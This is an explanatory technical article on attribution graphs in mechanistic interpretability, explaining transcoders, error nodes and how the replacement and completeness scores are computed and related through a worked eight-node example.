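# Replacement and Completeness Scores for Attribution Graphs

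## What is an attribution graph, and why does it contain error nodes?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) after a particular prompt. Its nodes represent things that were active inside the model during the computation, and its edges show how strongly one node pushed another up or down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings, use these graphs to propose explanations of a model's behaviour. These explanations are always partial because the interpretable units don't capture all of the computation, and error nodes represent the remainder. The replacement score and the completeness score, each between 0 and 1, measure how much of the graph's influence runs through interpretable units and how much comes from error nodes. Readers need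 such a measure because a chain of concepts leading to an answer looks equally neat whether it carries most of the computation or very little of it.

The AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) in March 2025. The paper introduced the method and both scores, building on earlier work by Jacob Dunefsky and others. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) now computes the graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the website Neuronpedia offers the same tool in a browser.

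Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer seems to require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, although a model could also have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found both routes in the attribution graph for this prompt. Units that represent Texas became active and promoted units that make the model say "Austin", and there was also a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

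### The model underneath

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first turns each token of the prompt into a vector called its embedding. The vector passes through the layers in order, and each layer adds its output to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer gets all its information about the prompt from this stream.

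Attention layers move information between token positions. The attention pattern, a set of weights that the model computes for each prompt, determines how much each position receives from each earlier one, and a linear map determines what it receives. In the Dallas prompt, attention has to carry information about Dallas to the final word, "is", where the model makes its prediction. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position and pass the stream through a large set of neurons with a nonlinear response. Before a layer of either kind reads the stream, a normalization step divides it by a measure of its overall size. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called its logit. Higher logits become higher probabilities, and here "Austin" has the highest.

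Individual neurons are poorly suited to explaining what a model does, because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks that re-express what a layer does in terms of features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name, such as Texas.

Interpretability researchers often test a feature by ablation, which means they remove its contribution, or set it to a baseline value, and observe what changes. For instance, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a feature's activation to zero, calculate how much this changes the reconstructed output of its MLP, and add that difference to the real MLP output as the model runs. By contrast, all the numbers in an attribution graph come from a run of the model without interventions.

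A circuit is the part of a graph proposed as the explanation, here the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin". It is faithful if the original model uses the mechanisms it describes. Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness and test it with perturbations. If the circuit is right, changing one of its parts should have the same effects in the model as in the graph. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and switched on California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

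### Training a substitute for the MLPs

The features in an attribution graph come from transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer: it receives the same input as the MLP and tries to produce the same output, but it has to do so with only a few active features. In the simplest version, with x for the MLP's input and ŷ for the imitation of its output y, the computation has two steps:

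z = f(E x + b)

ŷ = D z + c

The encoder matrix E holds one vector per feature, and the feature responds more strongly the better that vector matches x. The function f sets weak responses to zero, so most entries of z, the list of feature activations, are zero on any given token. The decoder matrix D holds the vector that each active feature adds to the output, and b and c are constants. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and y while keeping the number of active features low. z is far longer than x so that each concept can have its own feature. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen-3 family of open models have 163,840 features at every layer.

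In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), a feature writes only to the output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The imitation of layer ℓ is then a sum over all the layers up to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

If the model amplifies a signal about Texas over several layers, PLTs would represent it as a series of similar features, while a CLT can represent it with a single feature. CLTs take more compute to train. The Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a CLT with 30 million features in total.

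Attribution graphs contain error nodes because no transcoder's reconstruction is exact. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7% for their largest Haiku transcoder and about 11.5% for the largest one they trained on 18L, a small 18-layer research model.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

The replacement model is the language model with every MLP removed and trained transcoders supplying the outputs instead. The transcoders' errors are not corrected, and they compound because each layer receives a residual stream that the layers below have already distorted. For 18L with its largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. To exclude easy tokens, the test included only those that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model might therefore not answer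 "Austin" at all, which makes it a weak basis for explaining why the original model did.

The graph therefore describes a different object, the local replacement model, which researchers build anew for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. Then they freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, which means treating the recorded values as constants. The price of this is that the graph cannot show why the model attended where it did. Lastly, at every layer and token position, they subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's real output and add the difference back in as a further constant:

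e = y − ŷ

Since ŷ + e = y, each layer's output is exactly the same as in the original run, so every activation and logit matches.

This exact match follows from the subtraction, however good or bad the transcoders are, so it is not evidence that the features explain the output. Suppose the transcoders had learned nothing and always produced zero. Then e would equal y, the error terms would contain the entire MLP output, and the local replacement model would still answer "Austin" with exactly the right probability, without a single active feature.

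The match also holds for only one prompt. If someone replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland" but keeps the old constants, the errors and attention patterns will be wrong for the new prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

### Nodes and edges

What remains after the freezing is a large network in which the only nonlinear step is the threshold inside each feature. Its graph contains four types of node:

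- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt. The word "Dallas" enters the graph here.
- Feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position. A Texas feature that is active on two tokens makes two nodes.
- Error nodes, one for each layer and position, which hold the vector e.
- Logit nodes, which stand for candidate next tokens such as "Austin". The circuit-tracer library includes the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

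Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes and end at feature and logit nodes. The weight of an edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two. To find w, one starts with the vector that the source writes into the residual stream, follows it along every linear route to the target, and takes its dot product with the target's encoder vector. A route may go straight up the residual stream or pass through attention heads, which are linear once their patterns are frozen. Embedding and error nodes have no activation, so their vectors enter the calculation as they are. Where the target is a logit, the token's output vector takes the place of the encoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen first subtract the average output vector of the whole vocabulary, so that an edge into "Austin" measures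 how far the source favours that token over a typical one.

Each edge represents only the direct effect of one node on another. The influence of Dallas on "say Austin" through Texas appears as a path of two edges, and the direct influence of Dallas on "say Austin" appears as a separate edge.

These weights have a convenient property. Before its threshold, a feature's input is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. The stream at that point is a sum of everything that earlier nodes have written to it, carried there unchanged or through fixed linear maps. A dot product with a sum is equal to the sum of the separate dot products, and each of these is one edge weight. So the input h of a feature t is

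h(t) = A(s₁→t) + A(s₂→t) + A(s₃→t) + …

over all nodes s with an edge into t, apart from constant bias terms. If h(t) clears the threshold, the feature is active.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has an input of 10. The Texas features contribute 5, the "say a capital" features 3, the shortcut from Dallas 1, and various error nodes 2, while an unrelated feature subtracts 1. These contributions add up to 10, so they account for the whole input. We can then break down the 5 from Texas in the same way, and so on back to the words of the prompt.

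A computer finds all the edges into one target with a single backward pass, the operation used to compute gradients in training, and repeats this for each target. Hanna and Ameisen limit the targets to the 7,500 most influential features and report times from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters. The "Texas" box in a published diagram stands for several features with related meanings, which the researchers grouped by hand after pruning the less influential nodes.

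### Nodes that "pop out of nowhere"

The breakdown cannot be traced back past error nodes, which, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, "pop out of nowhere". In the example above, 2 of the 10 units came from error nodes, and the graph cannot show where those 2 units came from. An error node has outgoing edges because its vector is part of the residual stream and affects later features. It has no incoming edges because, in the local replacement model, its vector is a recorded constant that depends on nothing.

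The word "Dallas" may well have contributed to that part of the MLP output, but the original model computed it inside dense layers of neurons that the graph does not represent. If the transcoder had never learned a feature for Texas, most of the MLP's Texas signal would have ended up in e. The graph would then show error nodes driving "say Austin" and no intermediate step, even though the model had taken one.

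People also can't interpret an error node as they would a feature, by looking at the texts that activate it and guessing its meaning. An error vector is what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and one position on one prompt, and it may mix concepts the transcoder missed with small inaccuracies in those it caught. There are also many error nodes. 18L has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 170 of them.

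Without error nodes, the graph would be simpler, but the weights of the edges into a node would no longer sum to that node's total input, and a reader could not tell how much was missing. The edges out of an error node have known strengths, so a reader can tell how much the node raised the logit of "Austin", for example, even without knowing what it represents.

Error nodes sometimes dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, probably because the transcoder had been trained on little text of that kind, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reproduced the method on open models in a joint study by five organisations. They found the two-step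 path through Texas in Google's much weaker Gemma-2-2B as well, but report that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent for anyone to trace the important circuits.

The graphs for the Dallas prompt and the scrambled request are easy to tell apart, but most graphs lie somewhere between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so finding how much of the influence on "Austin" comes from the prompt and how much from error nodes requires a calculation over the whole graph, not just inspection.

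## How are the replacement and completeness scores calculated?

Both scores are calculated from the edge weights of a finished attribution graph. The calculation converts each weight into a share of the target node's input, multiplies the shares along each path to the output, and adds the products. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training cross-layer transcoders, gives formulas for both scores. Neither score requires an ablation or another run of the model.

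A graph with eight nodes is enough to follow every step by hand. It has two prompt tokens (e1 and e2), two features (f1 and f2), three error nodes (r1, r2 and r3) and one logit (t). In terms of the Dallas prompt, e1 could be "Dallas", e2 "capital", f1 a Texas feature, f2 a "say Austin" feature and t the logit of "Austin". The edge weights are made up:

- Into f1: +6 from e1, −2 from e2, +2 from r1
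- Into f2: +5 from f1, +2 from e2, −3 from r2
- Into t: +6 from f2, +2 from f1, +1 from e2, +1 from r3

### Turning edge weights into shares

Raw edge weights describe single steps well, but their product along a path is not useful. The path from e1 through f1 and f2 to t has weights of 6, 5 and 6, whose product is 180, while t's total input is only 10. Each weight is an amount of input to one node, and these amounts are not comparable between nodes. Shares of input can be multiplied along a path instead. If f1 supplies half of f2's input and f2 supplies 60% of t's, then f1 supplies 30% of t's input through f2.

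Negative edges complicate this. The input of f2 is 5 + 2 − 3 = 4, so as shares of that total, f1 would supply 125% and r2 would supply −75%. If the positive and negative edges into a node almost cancelled, the total would be close to zero and the shares would be enormous. Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the signs. They take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all the edges into the same target:

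A(v,u) = |A(u→v)| / (|A(u₁→v)| + |A(u₂→v)| + …)

Here A(u→v) is the raw weight of the edge from source u to target v, as before, and A(v,u), with a comma and the target first, is the share of v's input that comes from u. The sum in the denominator runs over all the sources with an edge into v. In the example, the absolute weights happen to add up to 10 for every target:

| Target | Shares of its input |
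|---|---|
| f1 | e1 0.6, e2 0.2, r1 0.2 |
| f2 | f1 0.5, e2 0.2, r2 0.3 |
| t | f2 0.6, f1 0.2, e2 0.1, r3 0.1 |

The input shares of each feature and each logit now sum to one. Embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges, so their total input is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published raises any total below 0.00000001 to that value. Dividing zero by this number still gives zero, so each of these nodes keeps a row of zeros.

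Normalization discards the overall size of a node's input and whether each edge pushes the node up or down. Multiplying all the edges into f1 by ten would leave their shares unchanged. The token e2 pushes f1 down and r1 pushes it up, but each counts as 20% of f1's input. Two large edges that cancel each other also both count in full.

### Adding up all the paths

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The path from e1 through f1 and f2 to t has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the shorter path from e1 through f1 to t has a strength of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The total influence of e1 on t is the sum of the two, 0.30.

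Real graphs have far too many paths to list, but matrix multiplication adds them up without listing them. Let A be the matrix of all the shares, with one row for each target and one column for each source. The entry of A × A in row v and column u is

A(v,w₁) × A(w₁,u) + A(v,w₂) × A(w₂,u) + …

with one term for every node w that could lie between u and v. This is the total strength of all the paths from u to v that have exactly two edges. In the same way, A³ contains the total strength of the paths with three edges, and so on. The sum over all lengths is the influence matrix:

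B = A + A² + A³ + …

B(v,u) is the influence of node u on node v. The row of B that belongs to the logit t shows how much each node in the graph influences the output. For the example, it builds up as follows:

| Path length | f2 | f1 | e1 | e2 | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Two edges | 0 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0 |
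| Three edges | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Total influence on t | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

So f2 has an influence of 0.6, all of it direct. f1 has an influence of 0.5, of which 0.2 is direct and 0.3 goes through f2. The two influences add up to more than one because the same path can run through both features. An influence of 0.5 means that half of the total path strength passes through f1, but some of those paths may also pass through other features.

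The series has finitely many nonzero terms because the graph has no cycles. Each edge between features goes up at least one layer, so no path can return to an earlier node. If a model has transcoder features in L layers, the longest path starts at an embedding, passes through one feature in each layer and ends at a logit, for a total of L + 1 edges. Anthropic's 18L model has features in 17 layers, so its longest path has 18 edges, and A¹⁹ and all higher powers contain only zeros. In the example, A⁴ is already zero.

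This also gives a shortcut for calculating B. Let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aⁿ) = I − Aⁿ⁺¹

because all the terms in between cancel. Once n is at least as large as the length of the longest path, Aⁿ⁺¹ is zero and the right-hand side is just I. The second bracket is then the inverse of I − A, and subtracting I from it leaves the series for B:

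B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This is a Neumann series. Subtracting I removes paths of length zero, which would otherwise give every node an influence of one on itself.

The matrices can be large. With *circuit-tracer*'s default limit of 7,500 features, a ten-token prompt in a 36-layer model could produce 7,500 feature nodes, 360 error nodes, ten embeddings and up to ten logits. A and B would then each have 7,880 rows and columns, or about 62 million entries. But the scores need only the logit's row of B, which a program can find without inverting a matrix. It takes the logit's row of A, multiplies it by A repeatedly until only zeros remain, and adds up the rows. The table above follows this procedure.

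### When the graph has several output tokens

A graph may contain logit nodes for several candidate tokens. Each node has its own row in B because it has its own incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues average these rows, weighting each by its token's probability, so very unlikely tokens have little effect on the scores.

Suppose the graph had logits for "Austin", with a probability of 0.6, and for one other token, with a probability of 0.2. Dividing each probability by their total of 0.8 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the embeddings had a combined influence of 0.62 on "Austin" and 0.50 on the other token, their average influence on the output would be 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.59. The division is needed because the tokens in a graph rarely account for all of the probability. Without it, the embeddings and error nodes would have a total influence of 0.8 instead of 1, and the replacement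 score would be too low even for a graph without errors.

Zhuo and colleagues avoid the averaging by using only the logit of the most likely token. They also test only prompts where this token is the correct continuation. Using a single logit makes the score describe how the model arrived at one answer, whereas an average over several logits also covers other likely tokens.

### The replacement score

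Every path to the logit starts at a node with no inputs, which is either an embedding or an error node. Together, these two kinds of node therefore account for all of the influence on the logit. In the example, the influences of the two embeddings (0.30 and 0.32) and the three error nodes (0.10, 0.18 and 0.10) add up to 1.

The replacement score R is the part that comes from the embeddings:

R = B(t,e₁) + B(t,e₂) + …

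with one term for each token of the prompt. Here it is 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62. The remaining 0.38 is the combined influence of the error nodes.

The score measures how much of the influence runs through features, but the formula doesn't need to mention them because an error node has no incoming edges and so can only be the start of a path. Any path that begins at an embedding therefore reaches the logit either through features alone or directly. The direct edge from e2 to t counts towards R in the same way as the longer paths.

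Ameisen and colleagues also use the influence of the embeddings to measure the lengths of paths in a graph. They stop the series for B after a given number of edges and compare the result with the full sum, which is the replacement score. In the example, paths of one edge contribute 0.10 to R, paths of two edges 0.28 and paths of three edges 0.24.

### A backward walk through the graph

The calculation is easier to picture as a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards. From the logit, the walk steps to one of the logit's inputs, with probability equal to that input's share. From t, it goes to f2 with probability 0.6, to f1 with 0.2, to e2 with 0.1 and to r3 with 0.1. If it lands on a feature, it steps to one of that feature's inputs in the same way. If it lands on an embedding or an error node, it stops, because those nodes have no inputs.

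The probability that the walk takes a particular path is the product of the shares along it, which is the definition of path strength. Because the graph has no cycles, the walk can't visit a node twice, so a node's influence on the logit is the probability that the walk visits it. For example, half of all walks pass through f1, and 60% pass through f2.

Every walk ends at either an embedding or an error node, so the probabilities of these endings sum to one. R is the probability that a walk ends at an embedding. Out of 1,000 walks through the example graph, about 620 would trace the output back to a word of the prompt and about 380 would end at an error node. In the Dallas prompt, one walk might go from "Austin" to "say Austin", then to Texas, and then to the word "Dallas". Another might reach Texas and then an error node, leaving the origin of that part of the Texas signal unknown.

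The walk is only a way to understand the formula. A program computes the probabilities exactly, so the scores contain no randomness. The walk also doesn't retrace how the model processed the prompt, since the model computes all the edges into a node at once and doesn't choose between them.

### The completeness score

The replacement score requires an unbroken path from the output to the prompt, so a single error node near the end of a long path counts against the whole path. The completeness score instead looks at one node at a time and asks how much of its immediate input comes from something other than errors. For a feature or logit v, this fraction is the sum of the shares from embeddings and features:

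f(v) = A(v,u₁) + A(v,u₂) + …

where the sum leaves out error nodes. In the example, f1 gets 0.2 of its input from r1, which leaves f(f1) = 0.8. Similarly, f(f2) is 0.7 and f(t) is 0.9.

The completeness score C is the average of these fractions, weighted by the influence of each node on the logit:

C = [B(t,v₁) f(v₁) + B(t,v₂) f(v₂) + …] / [B(t,v₁) + B(t,v₂) + …]

Zhuo and colleagues take the sums over all the features and the logit itself, which has a weight of one. The logit needs this separate rule because B(t,t) is zero, as no path leads from a logit back to itself. In terms of the random walk, the weight of a node is the probability that the walk visits it, and every walk visits the logit because it starts there. For the example, the calculation is

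C = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.72 / 2.1 ≈ 0.82

The weights make little difference in a graph this small, where a plain average of the three fractions would be 0.80. They matter more in a graph with thousands of features, most of which hardly affect the output but would dominate a plain average. With the weights, a large error in a feature's input lowers the score considerably if the feature is important and barely changes it otherwise.

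Ameisen and colleagues describe the completeness score as giving more "partial credit" than the replacement score. If 30% of a feature's input comes from errors, the completeness score counts the other 70% as explained, even if the nodes that supply it have large errors in their own inputs. The replacement score counts only the part that traces all the way back to the prompt, so C is higher than R in this graph, as in most others.

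### What the scores do at the extremes

If the transcoders reproduced every MLP output perfectly, all the error vectors would be zero, and so would all the edges out of error nodes. Both scores would then be 1. Otherwise, the replacement score can reach 1 only if none of the remaining errors influences the output, which is unlikely.

Both scores can be low but positive even if no transcoder feature works. If the transcoders always output zero, the logit gets its input only from embeddings and error nodes. Both scores then equal the embeddings' share of that input, which is above zero whenever some of the prompt reaches the output without passing through an MLP.

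Between these extremes, a score is a proportion of influence, not a prediction of what the model would do without its error nodes. A replacement score of 0.62 does not mean that the logit, or the probability of "Austin", would keep 62% of its value without them. For example, the error node r2 has an edge of −3 into f2. Removing r2 alone would raise the input of f2 from 4 to 7, and f2 would then raise the logit more. Yet r2's influence of 0.18 lowers the replacement score just as much as if r2 had helped to produce the answer.

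### Differences between implementations

Two programs can give different scores for the same graph because parts of the calculation can be done in more than one way. For example, Ameisen and colleagues mention that one can set negative weights to zero before scaling the inputs, instead of taking absolute values, so that only nodes that contribute positively to a target count as its inputs.

In the example, this removes the edge from e2 to f1 and the edge from r2 to f2. The inputs of f1 become 75% e1 and 25% r1, and those of f2 become 71% f1 and 29% e2. The replacement score rises from 0.62 to 0.74 and the completeness score from 0.82 to 0.885. Both rise mainly because the larger of the two removed edges came from an error node. Removing negative edges can also lower the replacement score. If the edge from r2 to f2 were +3 and the edge from e2 to f2 were −2, the score would still be 0.62 with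 absolute values, but 0.53 without negative edges. The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues and the formulas of Zhuo and colleagues both use absolute values.

The completeness score also depends on which nodes enter the average. The formal definition includes only nodes with inputs, which means features and logits. A program might instead average over every row of the matrix and calculate each fraction as one minus the share that comes from errors. Embeddings and error nodes have empty rows, so their share from errors is zero and they would count as fully explained, even though the error nodes are the unexplained part of the graph. Their influences always sum to one, so this would add 1 to both the top and the bottom of the formula:

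C = (1.72 + 1) / (2.1 + 1) ≈ 0.877

If the program added up the non-error shares instead, the same empty rows would count as completely unexplained, and the result would be 1.72 / 3.1 ≈ 0.55. Comparing completeness scores from different programs therefore requires checking how each one treats these nodes. For *circuit-tracer*, that check can start with graph.py, which contains the influence calculation according to Hanna and colleagues.

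Including the embeddings and error nodes changes the example's score by about 0.06, which is large compared with the gaps that researchers try to measure. When Zhuo and colleagues scored four kinds of CLT on the same 100 prompts, the highest and lowest average completeness differed by only 0.013. Their comparison is unaffected because they used one definition throughout, but a comparison across papers might be affected.

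For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build the graph step by step from the output and trace back only the most influential features. During this process, they count features whose inputs they haven't computed as errors. If a program applies the same rule to its scores, reducing the maximum number of features will lower the replacement score even though the transcoders are the same.

Programmers who work from the published pseudocode also need to check the order of rows and columns. The text of *Circuit Tracing* puts targets in rows and sources in columns, and finds the influence on the output by averaging the logit rows of B. The pruning pseudocode instead multiplies B by a column of logit weights. With targets in rows, that product measures the logits' influence on the other nodes, which is zero for every node because logits have no outgoing edges. Transposing B before the multiplication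 gives the influence that the text describes.

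## Why is completeness usually much higher than replacement?

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for two graphs of the same prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which their research model 18L continues with "telephone". One graph uses a CLT and the other uses PLTs, with 10 million features in each case:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
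| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Completeness is higher than replacement in both graphs, but the gap is much wider in the PLT graph. Going from the CLT to the PLTs lowers completeness by only 0.02 but replacement by 0.24, more than a third of its value. This is puzzling if both scores measure how much of the influence avoids error nodes.

The difference comes from path length. Completeness averages over single steps, whereas replacement depends on getting all the way back to the prompt, which takes more steps in the PLT graph. The definitions of the two scores give an exact equation for this.

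### The equation that links the scores

In terms of the backward walk from the output, 1 − R is the probability that the walk ends at an error node. The walk has to step onto that error node from a feature or from the logit. For any one such node v, the probability of visiting v and then stepping to an error is B(t,v), the probability of the visit, times 1 − f(v), the share of v's input that comes from errors. A walk can end only once, so these probabilities add up to the total:

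1 − R = B(t,v₁)[1 − f(v₁)] + B(t,v₂)[1 − f(v₂)] + …

The sum runs over all the features and the logit, whose weight is one. In the worked graph with eight nodes, the logit contributes 1 × 0.1, f2 contributes 0.6 × 0.3 and f1 contributes 0.5 × 0.2. These add up to 0.38, which is one minus the replacement score of 0.62.

Let W be the sum of the weights, B(t,v₁) + B(t,v₂) + …, again with the logit at one. Completeness is the average of the fractions f(v) with exactly these weights, so 1 − C is the average of the error shares 1 − f(v). That average is the sum above divided by W:

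1 − C = (1 − R) / W

C = 1 − (1 − R) / W

For the worked graph, W = 1 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.1, so the equation gives C = 1 − 0.38 / 2.1 ≈ 0.82, which matches the direct calculation.

W is also the mean number of edges in a backward walk, because the walk takes one step from each feature or logit it visits and stops at an embedding or error node. In the worked graph, 20% of walks end after one edge, 50% after two and 30% after three, so the mean is 2.1.

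The equation follows mathematically from the formulas that Zhuo and colleagues published, so it holds exactly for any single graph scored with them. It also holds for a graph with several output tokens, as long as both scores use the same token weights and those weights sum to one.

### What follows from it

Suppose we trace the output back through the graph one step at a time. Completeness (C) is the average chance that a step avoids an error, and replacement (R) is the chance that every step does. Completeness is usually higher because a path can have several steps, and each one is another chance to meet an error.

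Every walk has at least one edge, so W is at least 1 and C cannot be below R. The two scores are equal only if the errors have no influence or if no walk passes through a feature. A paper that reports a completeness score below the replacement score for the same graph must define at least one of them differently.

At a fixed replacement score, longer paths raise completeness. With a replacement score of 0.60, completeness is 0.80 if the average path has two edges and 0.90 if it has four. The second graph is no better at tracing the answer to the prompt. Its completeness is higher because the same total influence from errors is spread over twice as many edges.

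At a fixed completeness score, the replacement score falls as walks get longer. If completeness is 0.80, replacement is 0.60 when walks average two edges, 0.40 when they average three and 0.20 when they average four. The average can't exceed five, because each step has a one-in-five chance of reaching an error, which ends the walk.

Small differences in completeness can therefore matter more than they seem to. If the average walk has four edges, an improvement of 0.01 in completeness corresponds to 0.04 in replacement. Zhuo and colleagues compared a CLT that gives each layer a fixed number of active features with one whose layers share a single budget. The shared budget raised average completeness by 0.008 and average replacement by 0.04. The scores imply walks of about four edges for both CLTs, so most of the rise in replacement is the 0.008 reduction in error per step, multiplied by four.

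*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, reports a similar gap, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores also imply an average of about four edges, but they are too rounded for a precise estimate.

### Applying it to the two example graphs

Solving the equation for W gives W = (1 − R) / (1 − C). For the "telephone" prompt, this is 0.39 / 0.20 = 1.95 for the CLT graph and 0.63 / 0.22 ≈ 2.86 for the PLT graph. Rounding in the published scores can't explain the difference, because the true values could only range from 1.88 to 2.03 for the CLT graph and from 2.78 to 2.95 for the PLT graph.

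On an average step, the walk reaches an error node with probability 1 − C and a prompt token with probability R / W. Otherwise, it reaches another feature and continues.

| Where an average step leads | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Error node | 20% | 22% |
| Prompt token | 31% | 13% |
| Another feature | 49% | 65% |

In the PLT graph, each step of the walk is only slightly more likely to reach an error node, but it is less than half as likely to reach the prompt. The walk therefore passes through more features, with another chance of reaching an error node at each one.

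The PLTs' longer walks account for most of the fall in replacement score, from 0.61 for the CLT to 0.37 for the PLTs. If the CLT's walks were as long as the PLTs', its score would drop to about 0.43, whereas giving it only the PLTs' error rate would lower its score to 0.57.

Ameisen and colleagues measured path lengths directly for another prompt, an analogy about capital cities. The average was 2.3 edges with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. These averages agree in direction with the implied values of W, but they cover only paths that start at an embedding, whereas W also includes walks that end at errors. In the worked graph, paths from embeddings have an average length of 2.23 and those from error nodes 1.89, and the overall mean is 2.1. A walk can end at an error in any layer, often before it reaches the prompt, so W will tend to be the lower of the two measures.

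There are several reasons not to read too much into the exact values of W:

- Ameisen and colleagues applied their default pruning to the example graphs they linked to, and the printed scores may refer to the pruned versions. When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors, which stops walks earlier and lowers W. The full graphs could have longer walks.
- Average scores over many prompts give only a kind of average W. Dividing the mean of 1 − R by the mean of 1 − C gives more weight to prompts with a high error rate per step.
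- If a program counts embeddings and error nodes as fully explained, the equation returns W + 1 instead of W.

The equation offers a partial check on the last of these. If the scores for the "telephone" prompt came from such a program, the true W for the CLT graph would be 0.95, which is impossible, or at most 1.03 after allowing for rounding, which would mean that almost no walk passes through a feature. The published pair therefore fits the standard definition much better. The *CLT-Forge* scores don't provide a similar check, because an average of either three or four edges would be plausible.

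For the same reasons, the difference between roughly two edges in 18L and roughly four in Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs may be weak evidence about the transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues also studied a deeper, 36-layer model and averaged over 100 prompts.

### Why cross-layer transcoders have shorter paths

Models often strengthen the same signal at many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 in the PLT graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

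Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this repetition occurs partly because the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in many models, including 18L. Because of normalization, a signal that stays constant becomes weaker relative to everything written later. The model therefore has to write Copenhagen again at higher strength so that later layers can still read it. With PLTs, each repetition adds an edge to the path.

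Suppose, as a simplified example, that six Copenhagen features form a chain between the word and the output. Each feature and the output get 90% of their input from the node below and 10% from errors. The replacement score is the chance of tracing the output back to the word over all seven edges, which is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. If a single feature replaces the six and the error share stays at 10%, only two edges remain and the replacement score rises to 0.9² = 0.81. Completeness is 0.90 in both cases.

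Merging also protects against what Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking", in which one missing feature stops the reader from tracing the signal further back. Longer chains are more likely to have a missing feature.

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B. For several dozen prompts, including software licences, news articles and sentences they wrote themselves, they added up, layer by layer, how much the features contributed to the circuits behind the top output token. With PLTs, the running total grew roughly in proportion to depth. With a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1. A walk that reaches those layers has few steps left, because little lies below them except the prompt's embeddings.

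They attribute this to how CLTs are trained. The training penalizes active features, but once a feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little or no penalty. Doing as much as possible with early features therefore incurs a smaller penalty than activating new ones later. In their CLT for GPT-2, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers at every layer. The same incentive can also make a CLT skip steps that the model takes, and the replacement score then improves because the graph omits those steps.

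A higher replacement score therefore does not prove that the transcoders are more accurate. In the "telephone" example, the CLT's advantage comes mostly from needing fewer steps, and its error rate per step is only two percentage points lower.

### Which score to use

Zhuo and colleagues describe completeness as local and replacement as global, which is a good guide to when to use each. Completeness suits questions about single steps, such as whether the graph lists most of the actual inputs to the important features. Someone who only wants to know what activates "say Austin" doesn't need an unbroken path to the prompt, although the fraction f(v) for that feature would be more informative than an average over the graph.

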